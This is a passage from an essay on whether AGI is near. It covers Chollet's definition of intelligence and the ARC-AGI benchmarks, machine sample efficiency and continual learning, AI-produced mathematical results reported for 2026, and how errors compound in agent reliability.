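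Suppose two systems each start with 1 unit of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, one after 1 unit of experience and the other after 99. Adding knowledge and experience gives denominators of 2 and 100, so the first system is 50 times as intelligent by this measure, even though someone who only watched them play could not tell them apart.

Chollet defined these quantities by the length of the shortest computer program that solves a task, which no general procedure can calculate. In practice, a tester has to keep priors and experience roughly equal and compare skill. It is also unclear when to start counting experience. If we start from random weights, a language model has had a vast amount of experience and looks very inefficient. If we instead treat pretraining as part of the model's priors, much as Chollet treats evolution as the source of human priors, we measure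 efficiency by how fast the trained model learns something new. Much of the disagreement about how well models learn comes from this choice.

### What the ARC-AGI puzzles test

Along with the definition, Chollet published a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid into the second in every pair, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas that people grasp very early in life, such as objects, symmetry and inside versus outside, which keeps priors roughly equal. Each puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples, which keeps experience low. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but combines several rules. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first version and about 300 in the second.

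The third version, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Most of the games are private, and the foundation deliberately made them different from the 25 public ones.

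An AI's score on a level is (h/a)², where h is the number of actions a typical successful person takes to finish the level and a is the number the AI takes. The score is capped for unusually fast play. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

The human figures below for the first two versions come from the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The recent AI scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, except the 81.2%, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

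| Version | Human testing | Early AI score | Best AI score, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Two people scored 97% and 98% | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | At least two people solved each puzzle | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | At least two of ten people finished each game | 0.5% (best model at launch) | 100% with a provider's adapter; 81.2% with the standard set-up |

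The statement that humans can solve all of ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 is therefore about people collectively. A typical person would probably fail some of the puzzles.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8% in early July 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes the 30.2% score as a record at the time. In September, GPT-6 Astra got almost everything right with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% in November with an adapter but 70.3% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 holds the standard record of 81.2%.

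The most relevant result for Chollet's definition is how little experience Astra needed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines could finish the games.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI have probably lost some of their value as tests of novelty. The ARC Prize Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code for the puzzles' colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or the name of the test. The foundation suspects that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Chollet's formula puts practice in the denominator, so this training would make a given score less impressive.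 Developers could also train on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3, and a rise from 0.5% to 100% in eight months is a reason to ask whether they have, though the private games are harder to prepare for.

The action count also leaves out thinking. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the organisers paid their human players about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game completed. The organisers do not call Astra an AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings. Still, models have now passed a test that Chollet and colleagues built to measure learning from little experience, and did so in the way the definition rewards.

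### The case that machines learn too slowly

*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay originally titled "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", makes the sceptical case in detail. It puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. Its main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019.

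AlphaStar first learned by imitating human games and then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay compares this with an imaginary professional who plays 16 hours a day from birth until the age of 35. That is about 23 years of continuous play, far more than any real player has had, and AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much. AlphaStar's weights were also fixed once it began to play the public, so it could not adapt as a person would have. Some top players thought its win rate levelled off because the same few hundred opponents kept meeting it and worked out its weaknesses.

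The essay then argues that more data and computing power cannot make up for such inefficiency. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by the same factor again would take five times the world's annual electricity output. It adds that models cannot learn from video as they do from text, and that there is very little data on many skills because hardly anyone records, for example, psychotherapy sessions or closed-door negotiations. Most jobs also keep changing, so a worker who needs thousands of examples of each change will always be behind.

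AlphaStar shows how inefficient training can be when a system starts with almost nothing, but it is a poor guide to how fast a pretrained model learns. Like LeCun's teenage driver, a person new to StarCraft starts with years of general knowledge, which AlphaStar did not have. Astra had such knowledge before it played the ARC-AGI-3 games, and its results show that a pretrained model can need less experience than a person. So the figure of 2,500 does not apply to everything AI learns.

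A defender of the essay can answer that the people who tested ARC-AGI-3 could finish most of its games in a few minutes, whereas becoming a StarCraft professional takes years. This seems right, and it narrows the disagreement to the open question of whether models can keep getting better at something over months.

The calculation about electricity assumes that developers can make progress only by multiplying their computing power. Models improved a great deal in the following year without a comparable increase in the world's electricity supply, so other sources of progress must have mattered. The point about video is also weaker now, because V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of it. The essay's claim that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea no longer holds, because language models produced correct new mathematics in 2026.

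The argument about missing records has held up better. Inefficient learning matters little when a computer can generate the practice, and AlphaStar's 60,000 years of practice took about six weeks. But nobody has a simulator of grieving patients or of a particular company's politics that is accurate enough to train on. In such work, an AI would have to learn from a few real cases, as people do, or rely on general knowledge from books.

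### Words heard and words read

Sceptics also point to how much text a model needs. Alex Warstadt and colleagues, who run BabyLM, a contest for models trained on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears 2 to 7 million words a year, or less than 100 million by the age of 13. Meta pretrained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion word fragments. That is roughly 11 trillion words, about 100,000 times as many as a child hears by 13.

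This comparison leaves out what evolution has given the child, including a brain ready to learn language. It also leaves out the other senses, including the visual data in LeCun's calculation. A child hears most words in a setting that helps explain them, such as "cup" while somebody is holding one, and can ask questions.

The model also learns far more than a thirteen-year-old, who knows hardly any of the law, medicine and computer code that it reads in dozens of languages. But this breadth probably does not account for the whole gap. Even if the model learned a thousand times as much as the child, which is a generous guess, it would still have used about a hundred times as many words for each thing it learned.

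The contest's results suggest that a network needs less text to learn language alone than current practice implies. In 2023, the contest's first year, the best entries were trained on at most 100 million words but scored higher on the organisers' language tests than some models trained on vastly more. These small models had little knowledge of the world and could not hold a useful conversation, so the results show only that learning grammar takes less text than the standard comparison implies.

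For knowledge that people have written down, the 100,000-fold figure is weak evidence about when AGI might arrive, because developers have already met that data requirement. The figure is still relevant to things a model must learn after its developer has finished training it.

### Why a model in use does not keep what it learns

A model's weights stay fixed in use, so teaching it how a company handles refunds has no effect on later conversations unless other software saves the lesson. Even within one long task, the software can replace older text with a summary when the context window fills up (called compaction), and the model loses anything the summary leaves out.

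The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while it is in use, but networks trained on something new tend to lose what they learned before. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated it in 1989 with a small network that had learned to add one to a number. When they then trained it to add two, it quickly lost the ability to add one.

This happens because the same weights in a network contribute to many skills, and training changes them to reduce errors on the current examples. If none of those examples involve adding one to a number, training does nothing to preserve that ability.

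One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which works well but requires the developer to keep the old data and pay to train on it again. Another is to make important weights harder to change. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a method of this type in 2017. During training on a new task, the network minimises

error on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task, wᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on it. The number λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. The penalty for changing a weight is large if the old task depends heavily on it and small if it hardly matters. As the network learns more tasks, more of its weights become important to at least one of them, which leaves it less freedom to learn new ones.

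Continued learning after training also faces practical obstacles. A developer serves the same weights to millions of people. Separate weights for each customer would cost more to run, and shared weights updated on everyone's data could reveal one customer's secrets to another. A model that keeps changing could also become unsafe after its developer has tested it.

### Learning without changing the weights

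Developers have mostly tried to avoid the problem by having models learn within their context. In 2020, people gave GPT-3 a few examples of a task and it continued the pattern. Current models do this with far longer and messier experience. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it made up as it went.

How well a model learns during a task depends heavily on how much of its earlier reasoning the surrounding software keeps. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high when it retained its earlier reasoning and used compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with these settings. Part of the model's apparent inability to learn therefore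 came from losing what it had just worked out.

A model can use files to keep what it has learned for longer than its context allows. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays each ARC-AGI-3 game in short bursts to test guesses about the rules. It writes confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files, so it can reread them after its context fills up. It never trains its weights on the test games. Running an openly available model on a single graphics card for nine hours without internet access, the system scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. This is impressive because the method needs neither the largest models nor a developer's private software.

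ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* allows a rough comparison with a system that does change its weights. An entry from May 2026 carried weights from game to game and scored 63.1% on the public games for $4,788. In July, an agent that logged every frame and checked its guesses against the log scored 99.9% for $654. The teams reported these scores themselves and probably used different underlying models, so this is weak evidence about which method is better. The July result still suggests that an agent can learn a small game without changing its weights.

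Notes are likely to work less well for skills that people find hard to put into words. A new doctor can write down the dose of a drug, but not everything that makes an experienced colleague suspect that a patient is seriously ill. When there are many notes, it can also be hard to find the right one when it is needed. But a model can read its notes far faster than a person can, and if it has a complete record of its work, it can search for details that a person would have forgotten. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's prize for best paper with a system that writes code to search its own history.

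Developers can also retrain often. The official ARC-AGI results list GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. If each version includes lessons from how people used the previous one, the series learns from experience even though no single version does. Retraining works for common problems, such as using a new programming tool, but it will not teach the model how one office works, because the developer may never see that information and has little reason to train a general model on it.

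Retraining has one large advantage over human learning. A developer needs to train a skill into a model only once, and then every copy has it, whereas a surgeon who improves cannot copy the improvement into other surgeons. Training can therefore be worth the money even if the model needs far more examples than a person would. If ten million copies will use a skill, a developer can afford to spend a thousand times as much on teaching it as anybody would spend on a single employee. The advantage disappears when each copy needs different knowledge, which is the case that worries sceptics most.

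### Research on changing the weights

Some researchers are working on how models can keep learning after training. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write study notes on a passage, then trained it on those notes. They used reinforcement learning to reward notes that led to better answers. Without the passage in front of it, the model answered 32.7% of questions correctly before training on the material, 33.5% after training on the passage itself, and 47.0% after training on its notes. But as the model learned more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones.

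Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the forgetting in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They gave a small language model a large bank of memory slots and, when new facts arrived, changed only the slots that those facts used unusually heavily. The model's score on general questions it could answer before fell by only 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights and 71% with a popular method that trains a small add-on. It learned the new facts about equally well with all three methods.

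These encouraging results make it hard to argue that forgetting is unavoidable in neural networks. They are still far from showing that a model can improve over a year as an employee does, because both experiments mostly tested whether a model could absorb facts. Nobody has yet shown a language model that learns a complicated skill through months of ordinary work, keeps its other abilities and needs no engineers to supervise the process. A sceptic can reasonably treat this as an important missing ability.

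### Dwarkesh Patel's change of forecast

Patel, who interviewed Sutton and Karpathy, focused on this missing piece in the June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Patel had spent about a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with tasks such as editing transcripts. The models were often passable at first, but Patel had no way to give them the kind of feedback that makes a human assistant much better after six months.

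Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by giving a student one attempt, sending the student away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next beginner. Nobody would learn to play that way, however good the instructions became. He considered a memory file a poor substitute for practice for the same reason. He saw about an even chance that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work.

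But in the essay Patel expected a sudden jump in progress once somebody solved the problem, because copies of one model could work in every part of the economy and pool what they learned. Such a system might become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, without any further advance in its design.

By November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz discusses this as one of several changes that followed a METR report on how fast Anthropic's AI research was accelerating. Patel's earlier forecast, for 2032, was only for an AI that could learn a job as a person does, so the timeline shortened by more than two years.

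Faster research could justify a change like this even if continual learning is still unsolved. Researchers with capable AI assistants can try more ideas in a year, so they may find a method for continual learning sooner. AI research also suits a model with frozen weights unusually well, because most of the work produces code and measurements that the next copy can read. A model might therefore help find a way to learn on the job before it could do most jobs.

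## Whether models can produce new ideas

Some sceptics doubt that a language model could come up with the breakthrough that lasting memory may require. They think a model's apparent ideas are ones that people had first and wrote down. This objection is harder to answer than the claim that deep learning cannot follow rules, because these sceptics accept that models will do impressive things and dispute only what we should conclude from them.

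### Benson-Tilsen's argument

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023) defines AGI by how it affects the world. People changed the world by developing methods of discovery, using them to learn a great deal, and then building powerful things with what they had learned. An AGI is a system that has very large effects by the same route. By this definition, a system could do most office jobs and still not be an AGI if all its methods of discovery came from people. Benson-Tilsen adds that a fairly narrow AI that only searched for ways to build things atom by atom would also be an existential threat.

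Benson-Tilsen argues that we can't infer understanding from what a language model writes the way we do from what a person says. If a person says sensible things about an abstract branch of mathematics, we conclude that they have a feel for it, and could recognise the same structure in a new setting or say what would happen if a definition changed. That is reasonable because people have hardly any other way of producing such sentences. A language model could instead be drawing on the vast number of sentences it learned from, written by people who had that understanding. Benson-Tilsen says that a model's concepts are mostly "in the data". Its skill therefore shows that a powerful process of discovery took place somewhere, but it may have taken place in the people who wrote the text.

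He thinks that models can, within limits, combine concepts in new ways and draw new deductions, rather than merely repeat what they have read. But he thinks they cannot reshape a concept when it stops fitting, as people can, so people will be able to use some analogies that a trained model cannot. He expects more training to add concepts only slowly, even if the training never stopped.

Benson-Tilsen also thinks that when a machine does something that seemed to need general intelligence, we should move some way towards concluding both that the machine is more general than we thought and that the task needs less generality. He thinks people draw only one of these conclusions. On these grounds he put his median date for AGI at around 2075.

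When readers asked what would count against this, he named three things:

- a model that comes up, on its own, with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting and relevant as human ones;
- a model that does insightful science on its own;
- a model as good as the language models of the time, trained on 300 times less data (and not by copying from a larger model).

A proof of a famous conjecture is not on the list. Benson-Tilsen expected AI to do very well on the "algebraic" parts of mathematics, roughly those that need only existing concepts, and he admitted that he could not tell in advance how much of a given problem was algebraic. He wrote this before the results of 2026, so he did not invent the distinction to explain them away. But that uncertainty makes his argument hard to test, because any problem that AI solves might turn out to have been algebraic.

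### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. By choosing a different scale for the grid, Erdős got n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give many more pairs.

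OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. Although 0.014 is small, n^1.014 eventually exceeds n^(1+ε) if ε shrinks to zero as n grows.

Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used tools from algebraic number theory to show that the systems it needed exist. Specialists in that field knew the tools well but were surprised that they were relevant to points in a plane.

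OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model solved this one with very little human direction. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. One of them, Thomas Bloom, asked whether the proof had taught anybody something new about the problem and answered with "a moderated yes". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026). OpenAI collected these reactions, so they may be a favourable sample, though the mathematicians had their own reputations to protect.

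Benson-Tilsen could reply that every concept in the proof was in the model's training data. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* similarly argues that an expert in algebraic number theory who looked for a counterexample would probably have found one, but that no such expert had a reason to look. It also calls noticing an unexpected connection a form of creativity, which seems right. Most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so the model cannot have taken its conclusion from them.

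### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. In September, OpenAI's agents proved that blowup can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its total energy stays finite.

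People directed this work much more closely. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff began after hearing a rumour that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. When about 100 agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other prize problems and gave them the Euler solution. Staff also used another AI system to collect the best insights from each group and pass them on. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

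The basic strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Scientific American reports that most experts left the outside force out of the equations because they assumed it made no difference to blowup. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that the force might help them produce blowup. They stacked up infinitely many well-behaved solutions so that the combination blew up. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the combined force was no longer smooth, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The AI systems got past that obstacle, which was a large step in a programme that the two mathematicians had invented.

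Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on the same strategy with the help of several companies' models. They announced blowup with a smooth force for the Euler equations twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after hearing about their method, and Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work. The company thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

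This dispute matters a great deal for credit, but less for Benson-Tilsen's argument. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work was public, so the agents could draw on it either way. Buckmaster also says a language model generated the first proof Alpöge sent him. If OpenAI's model did learn something from their drafts, it may have been learning from another model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge went further and released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup with no outside force.

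### Hundreds of problems at once

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained 377 results, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). For most problems, people only chose the problem and wrote one prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Human readers have to check the others.

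Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Developers do not always report how many problems a model tried. OpenAI published ten results in August and said that each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not said how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

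Nobody finds a long, correct proof by chance, so the solutions weren't lucky guesses, despite the low success rate. But the solved problems are a biased sample, because they are the ones current methods could reach, and we can infer little from them about the other 91%. A fixed list of questions avoids this bias. In February, a challenge called First Proof posed ten research questions that were unlikely to have been in any model's training data. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models solved more than half of them within a week, with varying amounts of human help.

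The result that drew most attention in October was the model's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Both concern the Riemann zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … extended to complex values of s. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, holds that all these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part exactly ½. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis holds only that the real parts of these zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. Mathematicians had expected even this to need new concepts, but Alexander Dunn, whose techniques the proof used, is quoted in Quanta Magazine calling it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

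Another proof in the same release fits Benson-Tilsen's account less well. It settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the construction in the proof as completely new. The construction was made for one proof and is not yet a concept that other people use, but it is hard to describe it as something the model found in the data.

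### Two results in computer science

The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a standard form of the satisfiability problem in which each condition involves three variables. A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments of true and false. Faster methods than trying them all were known, but under the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some formulas, for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI's AI refuted this in October with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. If the exponent were the square root of n, for example, a formula with 10,000 variables would take about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is still too many for any computer but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

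OpenAI supplied a Lean proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Claude had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release. Computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, so the literature the models learned from favored a hypothesis that turned out to be false. That people found simpler proofs so quickly suggests that the idea was within human reach, and that few had looked for it because they believed the hypothesis.

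In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for minimum spanning trees, the problem of connecting all the points of a network as cheaply as possible, for example when laying cable between towns. A method from 1995 takes time proportional to the number of possible links, but it makes random choices and achieves this speed only on average. The new algorithm needs no randomness. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify. Researchers seldom give up credit for solving a decades-old problem, so their account is more credible than a company's statement about its own product.

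### The Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, but raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. On 20 November, Alpöge released a full proof that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked the proof in a day. They confirmed that the theorem in the code exactly matches the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that number theorists had already written in Lean's main library, that the code compiles, and that several independently written programs accept every step. Comparing the statements matters because a computer would also certify a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

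It is less clear how much Alpöge contributed. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", which suggests that he contributed more in the earlier stages. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is unsure whether Alpöge's record reflects skill with AI or better models and more computing power, and guesses that it is some of both.

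The proof is the best available answer to the worry about biased samples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who says that people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. Otherwise, he says, one could reasonably have suspected AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Some selection remains, since OpenAI had set its agents on all the open Millennium problems in September and solved only one.

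Whether the proof contains a new idea is still unknown. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that such a problem would need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* (Zador) says that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and likens Claude's approach to the deep search that the computer Deep Blue used to win at chess. Zador is not a mathematician, and it is too early for anyone to judge. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) presents,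 as a work in progress, a 265-page guide by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. The guide reduces the theorem to thirteen statements that it doesn't itself prove. If mathematicians find a concept in the proof that they want to use elsewhere, that will be the kind of evidence Benson-Tilsen asked for.

### Where answers are harder to check

Few subjects have anything like Lean, which lets an agent try thousands of approaches and reliably discard the failures. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including improving AI. That would cover a lot of engineering and a good part of science, but laboratory tests are slower and give less clear results.

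In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. A month later, nobody knew what the system does. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought a likelier explanation was that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

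Here the dispute does affect the originality argument, because outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how much its staff steered the agents. A proof is correct wherever the idea came from, and its text shows which known methods it uses, but a search that ends in one enzyme system leaves much less to examine. OpenAI's protein work is easier to assess because the designs were tested in a laboratory. About 11% of the proteins designed with GPT-6.2 bound to their targets, according to UA.News in *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026). However, specialised biology models helped with the designs, and people chose the goal. Neither result shows a model doing insightful science on its own, which is what Benson-Tilsen had in mind.

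### Solving a problem and founding a theory

Several critics object that solving problems was never the point of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, takes up the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that the product of mathematics is understanding, rather than theorems by themselves. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao warned that a company might solve Navier–Stokes by an enormous private search and add almost nothing to mathematics, in a thread reproduced in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and say that an argument is a proof only if it gives people insight.

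This is persuasive as advice about what mathematicians should value, but weaker as evidence about what AI can do. Under De Toffoli and Duede's definition, Claude has not proved the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis is still true and anyone can now rely on it. A weapon design or an attack on a computer network can likewise work without anyone understanding why.

In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, Aschieri distinguishes analytic intelligence, which solves problems by examining and modifying known concepts, from synthetic intelligence, which creates new concepts that are general and valuable in themselves. Aschieri thinks the best models have plenty of analytic intelligence, sometimes more than people do, but doubts that they have synthetic intelligence. Most of the results of 2026 fit this view.

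Solving problems and inventing concepts are hard to separate in practice. Around 1830, Évariste Galois introduced the idea of a group to answer an existing question about which equations a formula can solve. Mathematicians and physicists now use groups wherever they study symmetry. A strong enough problem-solver may likewise have to invent concepts when the old ones are not enough. However, a developer can reward a model today for a proof that passes a checker, whereas it took decades for anyone to see how useful groups were. Benson-Tilsen similarly attributes the gap between the two abilities to developers optimising models for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. This suggests that models' ability to invent concepts will lag behind their ability to prove theorems as long as nobody knows how to score new concepts.

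### What the argument can still claim

Models now reach conclusions that nobody had reached before, sometimes against the prevailing opinion of experts. So it is wrong to say that their answers are all "in the data" if that means they can only repeat answers people already had. Benson-Tilsen made a narrower claim, and much of it still holds. In most of these results, the model combined existing concepts to solve a problem people had posed, and no model has yet produced a stream of concepts that mathematicians have adopted for their own purposes.

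How strongly this supports a late date depends on what is needed to build AGI. Benson-Tilsen believes, though he says not very strongly, that humanity still lacks some of the necessary ideas. If the missing piece is an unexpected combination of known ideas, the models of 2026 are already good at finding those. If it is a deep new concept, like Galois's groups, their record gives much less reason to expect it from them soon.

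A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay proposed training a system on no human text, giving it only the basic axioms of set theory, and testing whether it can solve more than 95% of International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This experiment would come close to settling whether models can produce new ideas. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be astonishing and would probably mean the system had come up with interesting concepts of its own, since its data would contain no human concepts to borrow. But developers have little reason to try the experiment, because it would be an expensive way to make a less useful model.

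Mathematicians will get a slower answer as they work through the machine proofs they already have. The argument will lose its main support if people working on unrelated problems repeatedly adopt concepts that models introduced without being asked. If mathematicians study hundreds of these proofs and find only familiar concepts, Benson-Tilsen will have been right about what this generation of models lacks.

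## Judgment and reliability in real work

Mathematicians had stated the Riemann hypothesis precisely long before Alpöge and Claude proved it, and a computer could check the proof. Few jobs have such a clear goal or such a quick check. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most AI benchmarks also use tasks that, unlike much human work, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. A manager who asks for a report on a competitor may not know what it should contain until a draft turns out to be wrong, and may not learn for months whether its advice was good.

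Mistakes also do more harm at work than on a test. Suppose an AI saves an insurer $50 on each claim it handles, but each mistake costs $10,000. Using the AI pays only if it gets fewer than one claim in 200 wrong. Accuracy of 98% would be excellent on a test, but it would mean one mistake in every 50 claims.

People who think AGI risk is remote because models are far from human-level cognition can accept every success in mathematics and coding and still say that models are far from doing a job. Models may lack reliability (getting a task right every time) or judgment (choosing well when nobody can quickly check the choice).

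### How errors compound

Suppose a task has 50 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and an agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the agent completes the task correctly about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 95% of the time. If the task has 500 steps, the agent succeeds less than 1% of the time at 99% per step and about 61% of the time at 99.9%. An improvement that barely changes scores on a test of single steps can therefore make a useless agent useful, so a low completion rate doesn't prove that models have far to go.

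The calculation changes if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes. If it makes a mistake with probability p at each of n steps and repairs a share c of them, it succeeds with probability

(1 − p(1 − c))ⁿ

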